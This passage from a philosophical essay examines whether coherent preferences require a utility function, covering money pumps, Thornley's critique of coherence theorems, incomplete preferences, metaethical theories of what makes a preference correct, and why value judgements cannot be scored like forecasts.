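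The remaining premise is that the victim cares about the loss. This is hard to deny when the loss is money, and a trader could always charge something else the victim values. But whether the victim has paid for nothing depends on what their preferences are about. Suppose someone pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If they care only about which flavour they end up with, they have lost money for nothing, but if they enjoy the swapping, they have bought something they wanted.

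### From avoiding losses to having a utility function

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, uses losses of this kind to argue for much more than transitivity. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) starts with someone who loses a penny by swapping pizza toppings until they are back to the one they started with. It then describes Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million and cares only about how many lives he saves. He can buy a liver transplant that saves one life for $1 million, or a dialysis machine that saves three lives for $100,000. If he buys the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved two more lives and spent $900,000 less. More generally, if Robert's choices don't fit a consistent price per life, he could have saved more lives with the same money, though very large purchases complicate this.

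Robert might instead value a ten-year-old's life more than a seventy-year-old's, so that counting lives no longer measures his success. Yudkowsky answers with an example about trading fruit. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, and would have had three more apples if she hadn't traded at all. As long as she wants apples, she has done worse than she could have, however much she values oranges. Decision theorists call her strategy dominated, meaning that another available strategy was better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who avoids dominated strategies must act as if they assigned consistent values to everything they want, and he extends the argument to probabilities.

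He says explicitly that none of this settles what to value. Any of six rankings of the toppings would stop the pizza lover's losses, and Robert could avoid waste with many different exchange rates between children and grandparents.

Others have used the argument to predict how AI systems will behave. *Math for AI safety* (2026) repeats the idea that agents with cyclic preferences grow poorer, so competition may favour agents that look like utility maximisers. According to Harris's summary of a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, the prediction needs three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what expected-utility maximisers do. Even if competition does favour such agents, their survival does not show that their preferences are good.

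### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the link between exploitation and expected utility in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), posted under the name EJT. Many writers on AI safety had cited theorems as showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley checked the theorems and found that none of them shows this.

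| Result | What it connects | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Axioms for preferences, and maximising expected utility | They do not mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Sure losses from bets, and degrees of belief that break the rules of probability | They put no limits on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Axioms for degrees of belief, and probabilities | It mentions neither preferences nor losses |
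| Complete class theorem | Undominated policies, and maximising expected utility | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

Money-pump arguments connect preferences with losses, but they rely on premises one can reject, and Thornley thinks they fail to show that preferences must be complete. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. An agent violates completeness by having what Thornley calls a preferential gap, like the one between the careers in the army and the church. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where adding a dollar to the egg might not settle it.

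Suppose the owner of the egg swaps it for the album, then pays a dollar to swap the album back for the egg. Neither swap goes against her preferences, yet she ends up worse off, with the same egg and one dollar less. To prevent this, Thornley proposes that she never choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, she would not pay a dollar to get the egg back, because she likes that outcome less than keeping the egg, which she has already turned down.

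He proves that this policy never makes her act against a preference, provided that she knows what offers are coming, looks ahead and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose it did. Then at some later stage the policy would rule out an option B, because she had turned down an option A that she prefers to B, and would leave her only with C, which she likes less than B. By transitivity, she also prefers A to C. So she prefers A to everything available at the later stage, and with foresight she would have taken A when it was offered.

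Gustafsson has a more elaborate money pump, meant to force a loss on people with preferential gaps. It again relies on the assumption that options no longer available are irrelevant. On that assumption, the owner of the album has no reason to refuse the egg less a dollar. Thornley replies that writers on AI need a different premise, that advanced agents will in fact ignore their past options. He sees little reason to expect this, since remembering those options protects such agents without requiring them to act against their preferences.

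Thornley's policy does not help the grant officer or the professor, because its proof assumes that their preferences contain no cycle. If the professor followed the policy in the dean's second scheme, he would turn down B. The policy would then forbid C, which he likes less than B, so he would have to keep A even though he prefers C. Gustafsson's argument against cycles also does not depend on completeness. Thornley has shown at most that consistent agents need not have a single utility function. Bradley (2015) defends a similar position in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, arguing that rational preferences need not be complete but must satisfy a weaker condition that still excludes cycles.

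### Replies to Thornley

Several early commenters objected to the title, saying that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is plainly a theorem about coherence, whether or not it mentions exploitation. Thornley answered that people may use the term "coherence theorem" as they like, but that the claim about dominated strategies remains unproved.

Another commenter argued that an agent who remembers its choices will eventually look as if it has complete preferences. After picking the egg over the album, for example, it must act as if it preferred the egg to the album minus a dollar. Thornley agreed that past choices narrow the gaps in its preferences, but pointed out that the agent can still lack a preference between the egg and a slightly improved album. The agent might take a very long time to close every gap, or might never close them all.

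The most substantial reply is that agents with gaps in their preferences have their own reason to close them. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine two people who have to share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a change to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a change to pepperoni.

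Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract under which John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni with some other probability. If they set the two probabilities correctly, they will have anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. Both gain by their own standards, and the pair's preferences become more complete. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge as weak points that John and David have to agree about which offers are likely, and that in the simplest version they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

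In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) disputes their conclusion. His agent considers whole plans, keeps those that are acceptable now, and discards any that are clearly worse than a plan that was available earlier. He proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. He also addresses the worry that the agent will gradually come to rank all its options. Some sets of options will always remain unranked, however many choices it faces, even when it does not know which choices are coming.

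Wentworth and Lorell's contract is a better reason to change than the threat of a money pump, because both parties can see the gain in advance and neither has to give up anything he values more than what he gains. But Wentworth and Lorell leave the choice among possible contracts to bargaining. John and David could complete their preferences in several ways, and consistency does not determine how much each should get.

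### By whose lights?

A cycle is harder to repair than a gap, because the person has to give up a preference they already have. Whether the professor has lost out by his own standards depends on which of his preferences we use. He prefers A to A less $20, so he should not have paid the dean. But he also prefers A less $20 to B, B to C, and C to A, and by those three steps paying was an improvement.

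Most people would trust the direct comparison, since the same job with less money is obviously worse. A better argument for trusting it is that however the professor repairs his cycle, he will still prefer A to A less $20, and so will regret having paid. This is a good reason not to pay, but a weaker reason to change his preferences, since he could just avoid the dean. It also does not favour one repair over another.

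The officer has more to lose from choosing the wrong one of her three repairs. If saving the ten lives is the best use of the money, and she ends the cycle by moving programme A to the bottom, she will be safe from money pumps but will fund the wrong programme every year. She could instead withdraw all three preferences and treat the programmes as unranked. If Thornley is right, this need not expose her to losses, but she would still have to choose a programme.

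Becoming consistent also takes effort. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) draws on Bales's work to argue that behaving as an expected-utility maximiser can take a lot of effort and bring only limited benefits. If a cycle in someone's preferences could lose them only a few dollars, and only to a trader who may never appear, removing it might not be worth an afternoon's thought.

### Structural and substantive rationality

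Gustafsson would say that these calculations are irrelevant to his argument, because he does not claim that cycles are likely to cost anyone money. In his view, whether someone is rational should not depend on whether they happen to meet an exploiter, so the possible loss only reveals a fault that was already there. Philosophers disagree about whether there is such a fault.

A person is structurally rational if their attitudes fit together, and substantively rational if they respond correctly to the reasons they have. An official who wants people to go blind, and who trades off the risks consistently, is structurally rational, but on most views he is not substantively rational, because he ignores excellent reasons against wanting this.

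Niko Kolodny (2005), in *Why Be Rational?*, argued that people have no reason to be coherent as such. In his view, apparent demands for coherence usually come from the reasons for particular attitudes. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it is not has made a mistake, but we can explain this without a rule against contradictions. Their evidence cannot support both beliefs, so at least one is unjustified. Similarly, if "better than" is transitive, the officer's reasons cannot fully support all three of her comparisons. She should change whichever one they fail to support, and she then has no further fault to correct.

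Alex Worsnip (2021), in *Fitting Things Together*, defends structural rationality as a separate kind of rationality. He holds that attitudes are incoherent when, by their nature, anyone who has them is disposed to give at least one up on seeing them all clearly. On his account, incoherence gives people a reason to rule out certain combinations of attitudes when they deliberate, even before they know which attitude is at fault. He had argued earlier that responding to evidence does not guarantee coherence. Suppose a detective has strong evidence that the butler is guilty, and misleading but credible evidence that she has misjudged the case. Her total evidence might support both the belief that the butler did it and the belief that her evidence does not show this. If she held both, she would be following her evidence, but her beliefs would fit badly together.

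The officer's case is harder for Kolodny if her reasons allow her to prefer either programme in any pair. Then he cannot point to a preference that her reasons fail to support, yet the three preferences together still form a cycle. Worsnip can say that the combination is at fault. Kolodny can reply that if each preference is reasonable, nothing is wrong except perhaps the risk that she will pay to swap programmes and end up with the one she started with. If no fact makes any programme better, this disagreement matters a great deal, because coherence may then be the only standard for criticising her preferences.

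### Whether inconsistent people do worse

Whether inconsistency harms people in practice is an empirical question. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) searched the research literature for evidence that violating rules of coherence makes people worse off. They found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive preferences, none of which showed a person being continually exploited.

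They also looked at preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery but put a higher price on another. Suppose someone with $2 prefers lottery A to lottery B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. She buys B for $5, which puts her $3 in debt, swaps it for A, and sells A for $3. She ends up with no lottery ticket and no money. Of the 1,036 articles their searches returned, only four tested whether people lost money through such reversals. In all four, exploiting people in this way reduced either the number of reversals or their cost. In one, the reversal rate fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds.

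Arkes and colleagues then asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved further scrutiny. It concerned hypothetical bets that broke a rule of probability.

They acknowledge that a lack of evidence of harm from inconsistency is not evidence that it is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or failed to publish studies that found none. The absence of money pumps is also weak evidence about consistency in general, because few traders look for people with cyclic preferences, and a person who learns to refuse a bad trade may still have the preferences that made it tempting.

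Some of the other studies they discuss point against consistency. One tested the beliefs of 125 academics, almost all economists, about prostate cancer screening. The consistency of their beliefs did not correlate with accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In another, with more than 800 participants, those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average in the experiment than those who did not.

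By contrast, Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, found that people who chose more consistently tended to be wealthier. They asked more than a thousand Dutch adults to make 25 choices each about how to divide a budget between two accounts. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be the one. They scored each person's consistency with Afriat's index. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth, and the association held after they controlled for a range of other differences between households.

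This is better evidence that consistency matters than anything Arkes and colleagues found, since it concerns wealth outside the laboratory. But it does not show that becoming more consistent would make anyone richer, because people who are careful or good with numbers may both score higher and manage their savings better. Choi and colleagues also recognised that consistency was not enough for good decisions. Someone who always put everything into the same account, even when the other offered more money with the same chance of paying out, would get a perfect score.

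Wealth is also a better measure of success for a saver who wants to be richer than for someone with other aims. A woman who consistently gives away half her income could have a perfect score for consistency and much less money than her neighbours, and we could not tell from her bank balance whether she was right to give it away.

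## What could make a preference correct

Whether the woman who gives away half her income is right to do so depends on what, if anything, makes one preference better than another. Realists think a preference is correct when it matches facts about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Other philosophers think the correct preference is the one a person would have if she were fully informed, or the one that follows from what she already values. Subjectivists and expressivists think there is nothing for a preference to match. These views differ on what it would take to improve one's values and whether anyone could tell if they had improved.

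### Realism

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines realism as the view that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. These attitudes include desires, approval and disapproval, and judgements about what is worth doing, as well as those we would have after reflection. Suppose programme A, which prevents ten deaths, really is better than programme C, which pays for four hundred children's schooling. According to the realist, A would still be better even if the grant officer and everyone else thought hard about it and concluded otherwise. On this view, a preference is correct if it ranks the options in the order of their actual value.

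The best evidence for realism is how people think about clear cases. *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster, 2017) gives the example of someone who values torturing innocent people for fun. Most people would say that he is wrong and that his approval of it doesn't make him right. Realism also fits the way we disagree and deliberate. If two officers rank A and C differently, at least one of them seems to be mistaken, and an officer who cannot decide seems to be trying to find out which programme is better, not just which she wants.

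For a realist, people improve their values by bringing them closer to the truth, but this can make their values less consistent. Suppose the true ranking is A, B, C and the officer ranks the programmes C, B, A, so she is wrong about every pair. If she corrects only her comparison of A and C, she is right about one pair, but she now prefers A to C, C to B and B to A, which is a cycle.

It is unclear how the officer could find out the true ranking. Many realists hold that facts about value are not natural facts and do not cause anything. If so, they did not cause her beliefs about them, and it is unclear why her beliefs should match them. Philosophers call this the access problem. Naturalist realists avoid it by identifying value with some natural property, as water is identical with H₂O. We can study a natural property, but first we would have to know which one is value, and people with opposite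 values will propose different candidates. According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, realism about value requires as little as realism about other high-level properties. But many realists have wanted something more, such as a property that by itself settles what to do.

### Street's evolutionary argument

Street makes the access problem harder by asking where our values came from. Creatures that treated the danger of an action as a reason to do it would have tended to die early and leave few descendants. This helps explain why people almost everywhere value survival, favour their own children and want to repay help. Street thinks natural selection mostly acted on basic tendencies we share with other animals, such as a chimpanzee's sense that a threat to its offspring calls for protection. These tendencies then influenced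 the judgements people put into words. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, our considered judgements about infanticide would probably be different.

A realist has to explain how this history relates to the truth about value. If there is no relation, Street argues, relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. The realist can reply that people also steer, because they reflect on their values and reject some. Street answers that reflection only tests some value judgements against others, together with the ordinary facts. If selection distorted all our value judgements, the ones we use as tests are as suspect as the ones we are testing. Reflection might then make our values fit together better without bringing them closer to the truth.

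The realist might say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a better one. People who valued their children tended to leave more descendants, whether or not children are in fact valuable. The judgement links a situation to a useful response, like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. This explanation does not need independent truths about value, and Street argues that it is also clearer and better explains why we have these particular values.

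Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, puts an argument of this kind into four premises.

1. We have good reason to think that our moral sense evolved mainly to do something other than produce true moral beliefs.
2. If realism is true, this suggests that our moral sense is unreliable, unless we can confirm its reliability by some other, less doubtful means.
3. We have no other means of confirming it.
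4. If the independent evidence suggests that our moral sense is unreliable, our moral beliefs lose their justification.

So if realism is true, our moral beliefs are unjustified. Koon hopes readers will give up realism rather than their moral beliefs. The third premise is, in effect, that we have no ground truth for values.

To show that such reasoning can be compelling, Koon imagines aliens who feel strongly that certain regions of their planet are forbidden. The only reason they can give is that the regions are forbidden. Scientists from Earth then find evidence that these regions once contained radioactive thorium, which caused mutations in the aliens' reproductive cells, so evolution favoured those who stayed away. The thorium has long since decayed into lead. It would be strange for the aliens to learn this and keep believing exactly what they did before.

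Some realists defend the idea that evolution led us towards the truth. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this idea are flawed. Others, such as David Enoch, offer an explanation that does not require our ancestors to have detected the truth about value. On this account, evolution made us value survival because creatures that value it tend to survive. If survival is good, our belief that it is good matches the truth, although neither caused the other.

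Enoch's explanation assumes that survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in question. Sinclair and Chamberlain (2022), in *The Evolutionary Debunking of Quasi-Realism*, point out that anyone who tries to explain why our moral beliefs are generally true has to assume that they are. They think it is less clear whether a realist may assume this when replying to someone who says those beliefs are no longer justified. Koon requires evidence that is independent of the beliefs in doubt. Otherwise, one of the aliens could assume that entering the regions is wrong and then explain how evolution happened to give them the right belief. Enoch's explanation shows how a realist's values could be correct, but people with very different values could use a similar explanation.

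### What a fully informed adviser would want

A more accessible standard is what the person would want if she were not ignorant or confused. In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If Lonnie knew all about his body and his circumstances, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Railton holds that a person's good is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of him would want for him in his actual situation.

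Michael Smith proposed a similar account of reasons for action in the 1990s. He expected all fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in a given situation, which would make the right answer the same for everyone. David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. By valuing something, he meant wanting to want it. Unlike Smith, he did not rely on everyone reaching the same answer.

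These theories explain how someone can be wrong about what she wants and why she has a reason to care about the correction, which comes from a better-informed version of herself. On these theories, people can improve their values by learning more, imagining the options more vividly and reasoning more carefully. An investigator can test part of this. If the officer prefers C to A only because she thinks the ten elderly people have a few weeks to live, the investigator can tell her that they have ten years and see whether she changes her mind.

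David Sobel argued in 1994 that the fully informed adviser might be impossible. To compare two lives fairly, she would need to know what each is like from the inside. But part of the experience of living in an Amish community, for example, may be knowing little about other ways of living. Someone who remembers a hundred other lives cannot experience it that way. Even if she lived each life in turn and forgot it before starting the next, she would eventually have to remember them all and judge them from a single point of view, which might misrepresent some of them.

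Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. How people respond to new information depends on their character, which vivid experiences can change. Suppose the officer spends a year with dying patients, then a year in a village school, and comes to prefer programme A. Had she spent those years in the opposite order, she might have come to prefer C. If so, there is no single preference she would have when fully informed. Rosati also doubted that a fully informed adviser would have authority over the actual person, because the adviser may have changed so much that the two have little in common.

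A defender of these theories could say that a preference is correct only if every suitable adviser would share it. Lonnie should still drink clear fluids, since any adviser who cared about his health would agree. But the officer's advisers might disagree about A and C, in which case neither preference would be correct.

### Constructivism and the coherent Caligula

Constructivists also look for the standard within the person, but they ask what follows from her existing values. Hopster explains Street's version, known as Humean constructivism. A person's evaluative standpoint is made up of all her judgements about what she has reason to do. On this view, a judgement is correct if it withstands scrutiny from that standpoint, given the ordinary facts.

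Constructivism is hard to distinguish from some older views. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* notes that a broad definition would also cover several forms of subjectivism. Hopster suggests finding out what follows from someone's standpoint by asking what she would judge if she were ideally coherent, imaginative and informed. In practice, this is close to asking what an ideal adviser would say.

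In Hopster's main example, Laura thinks she has reason to order bluefin tuna. She can be wrong by her own standards in several ways. She may not know the species is endangered, though she would care if she did. She may know this and oppose eating endangered species, but fail to make the connection when she orders. Or she may never have imagined that anyone could object to a tuna dish, though she values being imaginative about such things. A friend who knows her well could point out any of these mistakes.

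Constructivism therefore allows people to be wrong about value without requiring any facts about value beyond the person. It also avoids Street's dilemma, because if the truth about value depends on our own values, it is no coincidence that the values evolution gave us fit that truth. People can improve their values by learning relevant facts, working out the consequences of their commitments and removing conflicts.

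The best-known objection to constructivism uses an example from Allan Gibbard. An imaginary Caligula thinks he has reason to torture people for fun. He knows how much it hurts them and how others will react, and he can think of plenty of other ways to amuse himself. Nothing else he values counts against torture. Like the official who consistently wants people to go blind, he passes a test of consistency, so a constructivist has to say that his judgement is correct.

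Constructivists have several responses.

- **Other people can still have reason to stop him.** This is true, but critics want to say that Caligula himself is mistaken.
- **No real person is like this.** The historical Caligula was probably not very reflective or well informed, so he may well have been wrong by his own standards. Street thinks that a fully coherent Caligula would seem more like a visitor from another planet than a human being. This makes the problem less pressing in practice, but the objection only requires that such a person could exist.
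- **Ordinary moral thinking may be less absolute than realists assume.** Hopster cites a study in which participants treated the ethics of early abortion as an objective matter in only 15% of cases, compared with 60% to 85% for robbing a bank to pay for a holiday. In another study, people became more relativist when the judgement concerned a very different culture or aliens. But nobody had tested a case like Caligula's, and surveys can only show what people believe about morality.
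- **A coherent Caligula is impossible.** Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, argues that anyone who values anything must value humanity. If she is right, consistency rules out some terrible values after all. Her critics reply that Caligula could value his own humanity without having any reason to value his victims'. Street also rejects the idea that valuing as such commits us to any particular value.

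The same issue arises in Derek Parfit's less violent example of a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. Street defended him by suggesting that, if we imagine him in detail, he may be like a monk who feels pain calmly and does not really suffer from it. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) offers a test that separates not suffering on Tuesdays from being indifferent to suffering on them. The man must choose between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, when he will be tricked into thinking it is Wednesday so that the pain hurts as much as usual. If he chooses Wednesday, he is not really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as ever, even though his preferences are consistent. A constructivist could reply that he seems irrational to us only because we care about pain on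 every day of the week.

Constructivism also limits what can count as an improvement. Hopster discusses a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who now despises his old racism. If nothing in the man's earlier standpoint counted against racism, a constructivist cannot say he was wrong at the time about what he had reason to do. Hopster replies that the man probably did have a reason he failed to notice, and that if he had none, it would be odd to blame him for missing it. But many people would say the man has become a better judge of value in either case, and a constructivist can say this only if his old values already supported the change. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, make a related distinction between preferences that change because we learn something and preferences that change fundamentally.

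### Expressivism and subjectivism

For a simple subjectivist, "A is better than C" reports the speaker's own attitudes, so it is false only if she has misdescribed them. For an expressivist, the sentence expresses an attitude, as "hurray" expresses delight, without reporting anything. On both views, much as on Hume's, a preference can go wrong only by resting on a false belief or by conflicting with other preferences.

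Both views avoid the access problem and explain why value judgements usually move us to act. They also explain how two officers can agree about every fact and still disagree about which programme to fund. But people often say "I might be wrong about this" and seem to mean more than that their facts may be wrong.

Simon Blackburn and other expressivists try to make sense of such remarks through quasi-realism, which Sinclair and Chamberlain describe as an attempt to justify how we ordinarily talk about value without accepting a realist theory of it. Quasi-realists have a minimal view of truth, on which "It is true that murder is wrong" is just another way of saying "Murder is wrong". On Blackburn's account, when the officer says she might be wrong to prefer C, she is admitting that she might change her mind if her outlook improved, perhaps through better information, more imagination or more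 sympathy. When she calls these changes improvements, she expresses a further attitude.

Andy Egan objected in 2007 that this account makes each of us infallible about our own most stable preferences. Suppose one of the officer's preferences is so stable that no change she would regard as an improvement could remove it. She can say that other people's most stable preferences are wrong, because improvement by her standards might remove them, but she cannot say this about her own. An expressivist can reply that she does not know which of her preferences are this stable, so she should have some doubt about each. This reply explains her humility, but it does not give her a standard beyond her own best judgement.

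If Caligula says that torture is good, expressivists can say that he is wrong and mean it as firmly as anyone. But if he already knows the facts and has no conflicting values, they do not expect any evidence to show him that he is wrong.

### The economists' true preferences

Economists often treat people's inconsistent choices as distorted signs of consistent underlying preferences. For example, Bernheim and colleagues' model of improvable choices assumes that each person has true objectives. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) ask whether there is any reason to believe such preferences exist.

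In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and said whether they would sell it for those sums. Both groups had the same options, to leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. It is hard to think of a good reason for this difference, but we cannot tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

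Some economists try to answer such questions by working out what people would choose if they reasoned without error. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who proposed that governments should "nudge" people towards better choices, appeal to the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues apply a similar idea to a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The researchers fit a psychological model to those answers, replace the parts that represent bias with the values that expected utility theory requires, and use the corrected model to choose the treatment.

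Infante and colleagues argue that this approach treats each of us as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. If true preferences reflected some objective scale of value, the scale would make them consistent. But the economists who use this approach want to respect people's own judgements, so the consistency has to come from some process in the person's mind. Nobody has described this process. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slower reflection, but reflection probably evolved later to support automatic thinking. We have no reason to assume that reflection could produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

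They illustrate the problem with Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. SuperReasoner is an imaginary version of Joe who has perfect reasoning, memory and self-control and knows everything about the effects of both foods. His knowledge may still not settle whether the pleasure of the cake matters more than the health benefits of the fruit. If he then takes whichever is at the front, he breaks no rule of sound reasoning. If rationality required him to have a fixed preference, he might have to invent one, and it would be misleading to say that Joe had it all along.

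Hausman, who defends a form of purification, replied that it does not require an inner agent. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach it criticises. One way to avoid the inner agent is to define someone's purified preferences as those she would have if she were consistent, without saying how her mind would produce them. But this definition does not show which of the grant officer's three possible repairs would give her true ranking.

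The objection does not apply to every mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for the same electricity have probably made a mistake, because we can safely assume that they would rather pay less. Prices rank the options independently of the customers' judgements, whereas the choice between cake and fruit has no such ranking.

### Which views make correctness checkable

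On all of these views, a preference can rest on a false belief, so a clinical trial of programme A is relevant evidence. The views differ on what else could count.

| View | A preference is correct if | Evidence beyond the ordinary facts | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | It matches the actual order of value | Conflicts show that something is wrong | Whether a consistent ranking is true |
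| Ideal adviser | The person would want it for herself if fully informed | Whether it survives information and experience | Cases where possible advisers disagree |
| Constructivism | It withstands scrutiny from her own standpoint | Her other values and what follows from them | The standpoint as a whole |
| Expressivism and subjectivism | There is nothing for it to match | Conflicts with her other attitudes | Nothing, since no further fact exists |

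Correctness is easiest to check under ideal-adviser theories and constructivism, because an investigator can study the person whose values set the standard. For example, we could give one group of officers detailed accounts of the dying patients and then of the schoolchildren, and another group the same accounts in reverse order. If both groups came to prefer A, that would be some evidence that informed officers would want A. If their preferences depended on the order, that would support Rosati's doubt that there is a single answer. A realist could accept these results and still ask whether informed officers are right.

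The experiment would also have to distinguish learning from other kinds of change. An officer might prefer A afterwards because she had learned how much the patients still enjoyed their lives, or because the accounts of dying had frightened her. An ideal-adviser theorist would want to count the first change and discount the second, but the officer's new ranking would be the same in both cases.

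## Why value judgements cannot be scored as forecasts are

Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on five of them. Her forecasts are consistent, since each day she also gives a 10% chance that it will stay dry. But they are badly calibrated, because rain should follow a 90% forecast about nine times in ten. If each day independently had a 90% chance of rain, five or fewer wet days out of ten would happen about once in 600 tries.

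The Brier score measures how far off she was. For each day, we take the difference between her probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and square it. The score is the average over all the days, so 0 is perfect and lower is better. Hers is

(5 × (0.9 − 1)² + 5 × (0.9 − 0)²) / 10 = (0.05 + 4.05) / 10 = 0.41.

Someone who knew nothing about the weather and said 50% every day would have scored 0.25. A skilled forecaster who said 90% on the wet days and 10% on the dry ones would have scored 0.01. All three forecasters are equally consistent, and only the outcomes show which is most accurate.

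Suppose the grant officer says she is 90% confident that programme A, which prevents ten deaths, is better than programme C, which gives four hundred children a year of schooling. Her penalty is 0.01 if A is better and 0.81 if C is. To score her, somebody has to enter a 1 if A is better or a 0 if C is, but we have no instrument that measures value. A realist thinks one entry is correct but may have no way to find out which, while an expressivist thinks there is no further fact to enter. We could instead score her forecasts of whether A will prevent ten deaths or whether the foundation's board will agree with her, but she could be excellent at both and still care about the wrong things.

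### The calibration argument

Philosophers often test theories against intuitions, judgements that seem true without any explicit reasoning. The officer has one when it strikes her that a life matters more than a lost sense. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, compared this practice to scientists adjusting their theories to fit observations. He thought the comparison fails in one respect, because scientists can check their instruments. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his critics could ask whether the telescope had produced them. Cummins wrote that the proper response was to point the telescope at things of known size, shape and distance and see how it distorted them.

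The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the resulting argument in two premises. The version below applies it to value and splits the second premise in two.

1. We are justified in trusting a source of judgements only if we have independent reason to think it reliable.
2. To get such a reason, we have to compare its judgements with what we know about the subject in some other way.
3. We have no other way of knowing what is valuable.
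4. So we are not justified in trusting our intuitions about value.

The conclusion is not that these intuitions are wrong, only that we cannot tell a good source from a bad one.

Cummins defended the third premise for philosophical intuitions in general by asking what conditions an answer key would have to meet. Irikefe lists them in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*. The key must cover the relevant subject and come from neither the intuitions under test nor any other source that itself needs checking, which rules out experts' intuitions. It also must not consist of cases on which everyone already agrees, since a test that everyone is known to pass would be pointless. A complete theory of value might meet these conditions if its authority came from its simplicity and scope, but an officer who had one could just look up whether A is better than C. Cummins concluded that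 intuition is useless, because "it can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

### Whether eyesight would pass the same test

The first premise seems to set a standard that no source can meet. If intuition needs support from another source, that source needs support from a third, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this regress creates a dilemma. If the regress means that nobody is ever justified in believing anything, intuition is no worse off than perception or memory. If we can be justified in spite of it, the premise is false. Anyone who argues for the premise will also have to rely on intuitions about what justifies a belief.

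Irikefe makes a similar point with an eye test. A specialist tests a patient's sight by having her read a chart, but he relies on his own eyes to know what the chart shows. Anyone who has tested his eyes also relied on sight, but we still think eye tests work.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson suggested that we can check one sense against another, for instance by running a finger along a stick that looks bent in water, but that it is hard to see how to divide intuitions into kinds that check each other. Irikefe replies that touch needs checking as much as sight does. He is right, but two unchecked sources can still support each other if they are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Sight and touch work so differently that they would be very unlikely to keep agreeing if both were unreliable. The officer's intuitions about lives and about schooling, however, may come from the same upbringing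 and evolutionary history, so one distortion could affect them all.

Events also correct perception. Avner Baz, another critic of philosophers' reliance on intuitions, says that people who misperceive their surroundings are liable to collide with them, whereas a philosopher who misjudges an imaginary case can only find that the judgement conflicts with the consensus. Irikefe answers that contact with reality doesn't guarantee good judgement either. He cites a survey in which almost 700 American adults saw a photograph of Donald Trump's half-empty inauguration and one of Barack Obama's crowded inauguration. When asked which showed more people, 15% of Trump voters picked the half-empty one, compared with 3% of non-voters.

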